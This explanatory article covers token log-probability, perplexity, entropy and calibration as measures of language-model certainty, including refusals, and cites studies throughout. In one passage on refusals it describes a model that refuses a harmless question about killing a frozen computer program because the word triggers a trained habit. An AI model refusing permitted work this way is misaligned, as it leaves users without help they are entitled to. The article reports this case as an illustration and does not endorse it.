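# Do token log-probability and perplexity show how certain a language model is, including when it refuses?

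## Token probability, perplexity and what "certainty" can mean

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, called a token, given the text so far. A chatbot writes its replies by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Because the probabilities exist for every token a model writes, researchers and software developers often read them as the model's confidence. They commonly use log-probability, which applies to a single token or a whole response, and perplexity, which averages over a text. Both measures have exact definitions, but people use the word "certainty" for at least four different things. This ambiguity is more troublesome with refusals, because a model can produce a reply such as "I can't help with that" very predictably whether the request was dangerous or merely obscure.

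### From a prompt to a response

Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model takes in the prompt as a sequence of tokens and outputs one number, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. Each set of probabilities is therefore conditional on all the text before it, including what the model has just written.

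Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "It is Paris." With the full stop, that makes four tokens. Suppose also that the model gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 as each came up (leaving the end marker aside). The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability: 0 for a token with probability 1, and more negative for less likely tokens. For a whole response of n tokens, the log-probabilities add up:

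ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

In the example, the four log-probabilities sum to −0.89. Exponentiating that gives 0.41, the product of the four probabilities, so the model had a 41% chance of writing exactly this string. The other 59% includes other correct answers, such as "Paris." and "The capital of France is Paris."

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

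PPL = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

For "It is Paris." the perplexity is exp(0.89 / 4), or 1.25. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step. The inverse, here 0.80, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Averaging makes a large difference for longer replies. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a set of worked examples for developers, prints the token probabilities of a 14-token reply that names the blue heart emoji. The whole reply has a probability of 72%, which sounds like moderate confidence, but its perplexity is only 1.02.

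Log-probability concerns the token that came up. Entropy concerns the whole distribution before the draw:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Suppose the alternatives to "It" at the start of the reply were "Paris", with probability 0.3, and "The", with probability 0.1. The entropy is then 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the model had drawn "The", the log-probability of the first token would have been −2.30 instead of −0.51, but the entropy would still have been 0.90. Entropy is the average negative log-probability over many draws from the same distribution.

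Developers can reshape the distribution with a setting called temperature, written T. The software divides every logit by T before it applies softmax:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(w) / T), where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over all tokens w

At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, the probabilities of the three openings "It", "Paris" and "The" go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2, they go to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The model and the order of the tokens stay the same, but the entropy is 0.59 nats at T = 0.5 and 1.04 nats at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Anyone who reports a log-probability as confidence should therefore state the temperature and whether the figure comes from before or after dividing the logits by it.

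### A given text or the model's own output

Perplexity has two distinct uses, both with the same formula. In the older one, the researcher supplies the text, such as a set of articles that weren't in the model's training data. The model assigns a probability to each token, and the resulting perplexity measures how well it predicts that kind of text.

AI companies have recently debated this version of perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the logarithm of perplexity on a held-out body of the company's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in the paper that companies use such figures to agree on limits to AI development.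 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, says that the measure describes the model after its first, text-predicting stage of training and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902. The same three models score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Log-perplexity barely changes while ability rises this much, so it can hardly show how sure any of the three is of a particular answer.

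Perplexity also has a lower limit set by the text rather than the model. Many sentences could continue in several acceptable ways, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a perplexity of 1. One problem OpenAI lists with the measure is that nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from the data.

In the newer use, the model writes a response and the researcher computes perplexity over it. In its recipe, OpenAI compares two replies by GPT-4o-mini. A sentence on whether artificial intelligence had grown in the past decade had a perplexity of 1.16, and a sentence of opinion on its future had 1.23. OpenAI interprets the higher number as a sign of a more speculative answer, but warns that neither number guarantees accuracy. Two replies are weak evidence for this interpretation. The second question also allowed more freedom of wording, and the effect of that freedom is hard to distinguish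 from doubt about the subject.

Perplexity over a model's own output tends to be low because the model selected the tokens itself, mostly for being likely. Text written by someone else was not selected this way, so the two kinds of figure should not share a scale. The statement that a model "has low perplexity" is incomplete unless the reader knows whose text was measured.

### What outsiders can see

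Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can compute all these quantities. For models that companies serve over the internet, access depends on the provider and is usually partial. OpenAI's chat completion interface lets a developer request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*, up from 5 in the 2023 recipe. If the model writes a token outside the top 20, the interface returns −9999 in place of its log-probability. An average that mistakenly includes one such placeholder in a 100-token response gives a perplexity of about 10⁴³.

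Truncating the token list also affects entropy, because the formula needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so the result is an estimate. If the top 20 tokens carry 97% of the probability, the missing 3% could add about 0.1 nats (if it is all on one token) or as much as 0.45 (if it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens).

Developers often can't get token log-probabilities from the strongest models, so they can't compute perplexity. Most of these are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities and temperature from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Access was inconsistent in the GPT-5 series even without reasoning. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support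 removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but got the same error from GPT-5.4 mini.

Access to log-probabilities has varied across Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud service, and the reference page of the software library LangChain gives a range of 1 to 20 candidates per step. A developer later reported in the forum post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the interface had begun to reject requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Another developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 3.6 Flash also lacked the feature, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still had it. These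 user reports do not establish whether Google withdrew the feature on purpose.

### Four senses of certainty

When someone calls a model certain, they may mean that one token has most of the probability at the current position. Log-probability and entropy directly measure this certainty about the next token.

They may mean that the model would give the same answer however it happened to phrase it. This is certainty about what it will say overall. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all responses that share a meaning:

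P(answer) = Σ P(y), summed over every response y that gives that answer

No interface returns this sum. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting.

"Certainty" can mean the model's confidence that its answer is correct. Token probabilities do not directly give this, so researchers have to elicit it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues), a survey of how models decline to answer, describes one method, which is to append a judgement to the model's response and read off the log-probability of the token "True".

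Or they may mean that the model is certain it should decline, which depends on the request and the model's rules as well as its knowledge.

A model can be certain in any one of these senses and uncertain in another. In the question about France, the first token is uncertain but the overall answer is not. "It" has a probability of only 0.6, yet nearly every continuation names Paris. The opposite happens in long reasoning. Once a model has written "so the answer must be Lyon", the token "Lyon" will have a probability close to 1, even if a fresh run might have reached another city.

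Being certain of the next token is also different from being certain that the answer is correct. If a reply names Saint Petersburg, the last token of the name has a probability near 1 given the earlier ones, even when the choice of city is doubtful.

A language model can have a high probability of giving a particular answer without assigning a high probability to that answer being correct. Suppose the favourite in a race of twenty horses has a 25% chance of winning. A good forecaster who must name one horse will name the favourite every time. A model that does the same will always give the same answer and will be wrong three times out of four, yet it could state the 25% chance quite accurately if asked for it.

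Refusals add three more distinctions between kinds of certainty. The first token of a reply may be "I" with a probability of 0.98 because "I can't help with that" and "I can walk you through it" both begin that way, so the next token is nearly certain even though the model could still either decline or help. A model may also refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program on every run, because the word "kill" triggers a trained habit, yet rate the same question as harmless when asked to judge it. It is then certain to decline without being certain that declining is right. Finally, a model might be sure that it has the correct home address for a private person and equally sure that it should withhold it.

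Software that treats these senses of certainty as the same can make mistakes in ordinary use. In another example from the 2023 recipe, OpenAI gave GPT-4o an article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether it contained enough information to answer certain questions in full. The recipe lists two of the questions as only partly covered. The model answered "False" for one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" for the other with 99.59%. Because each reply is one word, its probability isn't split among different phrasings, so the figure does measure how likely the model is to give that answer. OpenAI notes that it measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct.

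### Calibration and discrimination

Two standard tests compare a confidence score with correctness. Calibration is how closely the score matches the frequency of right answers. If a score is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers that receive 70% are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

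Take ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and three ways of scoring them.

| Scores | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for all ten | Exact | 0.50 |
| 0.80 for five answers (four right), 0.60 for five (three right) | Exact in both groups | 0.62 |
| 0.99 for the seven right, 0.95 for the three wrong | Poor: the average score is 0.98 | 1.00 |

The middle figure comes from 21 pairs. The right answer scores higher in eight, the two answers tie in ten, and the wrong answer scores higher in three. Counting each tie as half gives 13 out of 21.

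Uniform scores of 0.70 are calibrated but useless for picking out errors. The overconfident scores at the bottom would badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.97 would catch all three mistakes. Which property matters depends on the job. OpenAI suggests automatically accepting a model's classifications of news headlines above some threshold and sending the rest to a person. Discrimination is what matters there, provided that someone has set the threshold on labelled examples. Calibration is needed when someone relies on the number itself, such as a doctor who hears "70% likely".

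Perplexity ranges from 1 upwards, so calibration does not apply to it directly. Its inverse lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.80 for "It is Paris.", but the formula does not guarantee that 80% of answers with that value are correct. Whether they are has to be tested by experiment.

### Kinds of refusal

A refusal is any response that declines to answer, whatever the reason. A policy refusal declines a request because it counts as harmful, private, copyrighted or otherwise not allowed. An abstention is a refusal given because the model lacks the knowledge to answer or the question leaves out necessary information. Usage varies, and Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for every kind of refusal.

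Wen and colleagues describe an idealised system in which confidence is only one of three factors that determine whether the system answers. It scores each exchange from 0 to 1 on how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response accord with human values. The system declines if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, it combines the scores using a rule that the designer chooses. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent might score 1 for answerability, 0.95 for confidence and 0 for values. The system would refuse it, and would still refuse if the confidence score were 0.2. A deployed model doesn't have these separate scores, but Wen and colleagues note that answerability and values are difficult to model in terms of confidence.

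von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, draw a similar line between refusals where the model "cannot" comply and those where it "should not", and divide the two into 16 categories. One refusal can belong to several of them, as when a model declines medical advice because it lacks the patient's records and also because its rules discourage diagnosis. Even the prior question, whether a reply is a refusal, has no firm answer. The researchers had four people label 500 cases independently, and they define a refusal as a reply that a chosen share of the labellers call one. With a threshold of one half, two votes out of four are enough. With a threshold of 1, all four must agree, so the same replies can yield a lower refusal rate.

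Some policy refusals come from systems outside the model. OpenAI runs separate classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 writes, and these can block a response partway through. The model's token probabilities up to that point apply to the answer it was writing and don't measure the decision to stop it. When the model writes the refusal itself, OpenAI provides the log-probabilities of those tokens in a separate field. These apply only to that particular wording, so they don't give the total probability that the model would decline in any words.

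The last kind is an artefact of grading. On a multiple-choice test, an automatic grader typically searches the reply for a letter. A model may discuss all four options and pick none, give its choice in a format the grader does not recognise, or reach the length limit before answering. If the grader can only mark replies as right, wrong or refused, it may mark these as refused. Wen and colleagues would not count some of them as refusals, because they class ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions. If a benchmark does count these replies as refusals, fixing its grading script can by itself lower the reported refusal rate.

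## Whether the probability of an answer matches how often it is right

The first stage of training gives a sound theoretical reason to expect a language model's probabilities to match frequencies. Developers feed the model a large body of text and, at each position, score it by the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average score over the text is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Training adjusts the model to minimize this average. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model.

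### Why log loss favours the true frequency

Suppose that sentences of a certain kind continue with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" 30% of the time, and that nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its expected loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7.

| Probability given to "yes" | Expected loss (nats) |
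|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

At 0.99, the model loses almost nothing when "yes" comes up but 4.61 nats whenever "no" does, against 1.20 nats at 0.70.

Some other scoring rules lack this property. If the trainer rewarded the model with the probability it had placed on the right word, the expected reward would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. That is highest at q = 1, so the model would maximise its reward by exaggerating its confidence. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if the true probability minimises it.

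Real models never reach the lowest possible loss, so the argument needs a weaker condition. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that, for yes-or-no predictions, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing each output value with another would lower its loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% in a large group of cases where the true frequency is 70%. Replacing every 90% with 70% would cut the average loss in that group from 0.765 to 0.611. A large network could represent this correction with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that thorough training will already have found it.

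They also give an example where minimising log loss doesn't produce calibrated probabilities. It uses logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve. Points of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and points of the other class between −1 and 3. The two classes are equally likely anywhere from −1 to 1, but the fitted curve rises steadily through that stretch and equals 0.5 only at the centre. This curve has the lowest log loss of any that logistic regression can fit, yet it is miscalibrated because the method can't produce the corrected curve.

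### What the argument does not cover

The argument applies to averages over text like the training data, and a benchmark can differ greatly from that text. Log loss also measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, which may be false. If 70% of web pages that begin a certain sentence finish it with a popular myth, the model minimizes its log loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.7. For this reason, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, do not include TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, among the datasets on which they expect calibration.

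A calibrated model can also be wrong most of the time. If it has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it is calibrated, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on such errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They use the model's probabilities to classify statements as valid or invalid, and show that its error rate when it writes text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus correction terms. One term measures miscalibration, which they argue is small in base models. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

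The last gap comes from post-training, much of which doesn't use log loss. Suppose that developers train the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, where q is the chance that the model writes "yes", its expected reward is again 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when the model always writes "yes", the answer more likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues make a related point that guessing has a better expected score than "I don't know" on benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers more.

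### Image classifiers

Log loss doesn't guarantee calibration even when it is the training objective. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old five-layer image classifier, LeNet, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error, or ECE:

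ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The ECE was 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet, which was more accurate but had confidence much higher than its accuracy. Figures from different papers are only roughly comparable, because researchers choose the bins differently. For example, Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of predictions.

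The training curves suggest a cause. Late in training, the ResNet's log loss on new pictures rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can lower the training loss only by becoming more confident, and this extra confidence isn't justified on new pictures. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that language models mostly avoid this problem because their developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas builders of image classifiers watch the error rate.

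Guo and colleagues also found a fix that takes little compute, temperature scaling. They chose the temperature that minimised log loss on labelled examples held out from training. This reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Its accuracy stayed the same, because temperature doesn't change which class is most likely.

### Multiple-choice questions and self-assessment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the calibration of Anthropic's language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers with letters and compared the probability of each letter with how often that answer was right. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

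When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose this option too rarely. The models were apparently better at comparing concrete options than at judging whether any of them was right.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues used two other scores. The first, P(True), is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and for the 52-billion-parameter models, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further on short answers, but less on code and long mathematical solutions. Answers from smaller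 models were easier for models of every size to judge, perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it.

The second score, P(IK), for "I know", is a prediction made before the model answers. The researchers drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model, with an added output, to predict the share it would get right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. Its AUROC was only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.606 on a story-completion test, where it gave low scores to everything. Training on four kinds of task raised the AUROC to 0.752 on GSM8K, which was not one of the four, and to 0.853 on story completion. A model can learn to predict its own success, but this ability transfers only partly from one kind of question to another.

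### What post-training does to the numbers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two calibration plots, one for the base model and one for the post-trained model. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and compare the model's confidence in each of the options A to D with how often that option was right. OpenAI describes the base model as highly calibrated and reports that post-training hurt its calibration significantly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that the plots cover multiple-choice answers, not the text that GPT-4 generates.

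Kadavath and colleagues had already seen the same effect in a model trained on human ratings. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.90 into 0.71. Post-training seems to have exaggerated that model's probabilities fairly evenly without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

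How often a high-probability answer is right also differs between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's chosen answers to US medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96, while GPT-3.5's were right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Later models often give probabilities at or near 1.0. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A correction fitted to labelled answers kept GPT-4o's expected calibration error at or below 4.8% on every benchmark tested. But this kind of correction gives the same adjusted value to every answer with a raw confidence of 1.0, so it can't separate right from wrong among nearly half of GPT-4o mini's MMLU answers.

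### Calibration at the level of meaning

Multiple-choice tests don't measure how sure a model is of an answer it could phrase in many ways. To measure this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. They used the share of replies in the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of 50 replies name Paris, 10 name Rome and 5 name Berlin, the model's answer is Paris with a confidence of 0.70. Semantic entropy, a related measure, also groups replies by meaning. The method needs only the replies, so it works even when a provider withholds log-probabilities, but it takes 50 runs per question.

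The experiment covered base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions in a few words, in a full sentence or with written-out reasoning, giving more than 650 combinations. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, unlike in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues.

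Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about relabelling to explain how training on single tokens could produce calibrated answers. If a base model gives its most common answer in 70% of runs on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making every phrasing of that answer a little less likely. It would have to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, which requires some internal estimate of which answer the reply will reach. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can estimate from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

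To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict this distribution directly from the question. Models whose add-ons predicted it more accurately were better calibrated. The test used one family of models and one set of mathematics problems, and some steps of the theory remain unproved. Still, the theory explains more than the observation that base models are calibrated, because it also predicts where calibration should fail.

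Many post-trained models in the experiment were miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model, and the second was trained further on example conversations, still with log loss. The third had that same training and then direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour replies that raters preferred over ones they rejected. Only the third was significantly miscalibrated, as expected from the log-loss argument, but three versions of one model are too few to show how general the pattern is.

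### Answers that follow written-out reasoning

Reasoning models add a difficulty that affects even a single-token answer. The probability of the answer token is conditional on the reasoning that the model has just written. The probability of reaching that answer from the question alone is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r), summed over every chain of reasoning r

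Suppose a model reaches 42 in 60% of its attempts at a problem and 36 in the other 40%, and each time writes its final answer with a probability of 0.99. A user who sees only one attempt sees 0.99 whichever answer appears. Yet these answers are right about 60% of the time if the correct answer is 42, and about 40% of the time if it is 36.

The 0.99 may be perfectly calibrated as a prediction of text, because the reasoning nearly always determines which number comes next, in wrong solutions as well as right ones. But it isn't the probability that 36 solves the problem.

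Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how a model's certainty in its answer changes as it reasons for longer. They gave three open-weight reasoning models the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. After every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, they made the model give a final answer and recorded its certainty as the lowest probability among the answer's tokens. They repeated this with 64 random seeds. Average certainty began between about 0.2 and 0.4 and rose towards 1 as the reasoning grew longer. The number of correct answers levelled off much sooner, after roughly 10,000 tokens for two of the models and 20,000 for the third.

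Nogueira and colleagues propose using this certainty to decide when a model should stop reasoning or decline to answer. With a certainty threshold of 0.99, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 13.98 right answers by 31,000 tokens. Its score when each wrong answer lost a point implies that it also averaged 14.76 wrong ones. Answers to which the model gave a certainty of at least 0.99 were therefore right only about 49% of the time. The same calculation gives about 84% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

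Answers that reached the certainty threshold late were especially unreliable. The DeepSeek model's score with the one-point penalty peaked at 6.91 after 11,000 tokens and had fallen to −0.78 by 31,000, so the answers that crossed the threshold in between were more often wrong than right. Stopping early saved computation with little loss of accuracy, but the signal that triggered the stop was a poor estimate of the chance of being right.

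Repeated sampling avoids this problem because each run starts from the question, but its confidence can still differ from accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the confidence is 0.60, but on problems like this the most common answer is almost always right. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration here, because the model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a harder set of mathematics problems.

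How a reasoning model is trained may also affect its calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA, estimating confidence from ten samples per question. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.026 lower for GLM-Z1-32B, which was trained with both example solutions and reinforcement learning. It was 0.042 higher for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 0.073 and 0.015 higher for two trained only on examples. The paper attributes these differences to the training method, but it covers only one or two models per method, so other differences between the models could be responsible. Training on examples normally uses log loss, which should in simple theory encourage calibrated probabilities, so the last two results are unexpected unless the written-out reasoning itself upset the calibration.

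### Confidence stated in words

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. The percentage it states differs from the probability of the tokens that express it. For example, a model may assign a probability of 0.99 to writing "70%". The stated figure can therefore be accurate even when post-training has pushed the token probabilities of the answers towards 1. In 2023, researchers compared stated confidence with token probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of factual questions. The stated figures were typically better calibrated, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

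Developers can also train a model to state a confidence that matches how often it is right. One method penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty, the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule like log loss, which means the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. If the model is right 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7.

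*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares training with the Brier score against reinforcement learning with uncertainty targets derived from entropy. On factual questions like those used in training, the entropy method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 41.99% to 7.2%. GSM8K is the more informative test because neither method had trained the model on that kind of task.

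| Method | ECE on GSM8K | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.22% | 0.54 |
| Original model with written-out reasoning | 22.25% | 0.62 |
| Brier training | 33.28% | 0.67 |
| Entropy training | 3.15% | 0.67 |

The two trained models ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well, but one had more than ten times the expected calibration error (ECE) of the other. Reporting only ECE would therefore greatly overstate how much entropy training helps identify mistakes. At an AUROC of 0.67, the wrong answer is still ranked higher in about a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

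Other researchers leave the model as it is and correct its confidence afterwards. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a base model to calibrate its post-trained version without changing the parameters of either. It warns that better calibration may lead users to trust outputs that are still wrong.

### When the right answer is a distribution

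All these tests assume that a question has a right answer. A request to flip a coin has no right answer, since "heads" and "tails" are equally acceptable, and a model can be wrong only in how often it chooses each. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten tasks of this kind. They ran each task five times with a plain request and five times with wording that asked for a fair or random choice. The table shows the average probability of the chosen answer under the second wording.

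| Task | Fair probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a fair die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.6 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both models answered "heads" and "4" in every run. The explicit wording helped in some cases and made things worse in others. It reduced GPT-4.1's probability for its chosen Shakespeare play from 0.66 to 0.2, but raised DeepSeek-Chat's probability for its chosen card from 0.6 to 0.994. The models still gave the correct odds when they explained their answers or the researchers questioned them, so the relevant information was available but didn't determine which token they chose.

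The experiment is small. Under the plain wording, DeepSeek-Chat's average probability for "4" was only 0.3, yet it answered "4" all five times. At that probability, five fours in a row would happen about once in 400 tries, so the reported number may not describe the process that produced the answers. Toney-Wails and Wails tested no base models, so their results can't show how much of the bias comes from post-training and how much from people's habit of writing "heads" first.

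Whether the model is well calibrated on the coin flip depends on the test. Every reply was valid, so if a grader checks only validity, accuracy is 100% at a confidence of 0.999, which is almost perfect calibration. But a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, so the model's probability is too high by almost 0.5. Toney-Wails and Wails recommend that evaluations of such tasks measure both validity and agreement with the intended distribution. Agreement with the distribution matters in a simulation, for example, because a program that asked GPT-4.1 for 1,000 separate coin flips would get about 999 heads.

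## How length, wording and format change the score

The probability of a reply depends on its length and wording as well as on the answer it gives. Length and wording can affect the score enough that a less certain answer scores better than a more certain one.

### Length and averaging

Each added token multiplies the probability of a response by a number no greater than 1. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a 4-token reply has a probability of 0.81 and a 40-token reply has a probability of 0.13. The longer reply may give the same answer in a full sentence with a polite opening. Perplexity is 1.05 for both replies because it averages over the tokens.

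Averaging removes this penalty but can hide an unlikely token among likely ones. Suppose a model gives the token for a city a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The perplexity is 1.36 if the reply has 4 tokens and 1.04 if it has 40. The 40-token reply looks slightly more certain than one in which every token had 0.95, although the model had only a 30% chance of writing that city. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that averaging assumes uncertainty doesn't depend on length. They use it because it has had some success in practice, but find little theoretical justification for it.

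In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on translation, news summarisation and GSM8K school mathematics problems. They fitted straight lines to show how uncertainty scores and output quality change with length. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on normalised scales. In the first two rows, a positive slope means that longer outputs look less certain.

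| Measure | German–English translation | Summaries | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability of the whole response | 0.445 | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| Logarithm of perplexity | −0.076 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Quality of the output | −0.027 | 0.062 | −0.277 |

As outputs got longer, their total probability fell, making them look less certain, but their perplexity also fell, making them look more certain. In translation, length was almost unrelated to quality, so both trends were misleading. On GSM8K, longer solutions were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps, yet their lower perplexity made them look more certain.

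Vashurin and colleagues correct a score by subtracting the value that the fitted line predicts for an output of that length. If quality also depends on length, they put that trend back:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − uncertainty predicted from length − quality predicted from length

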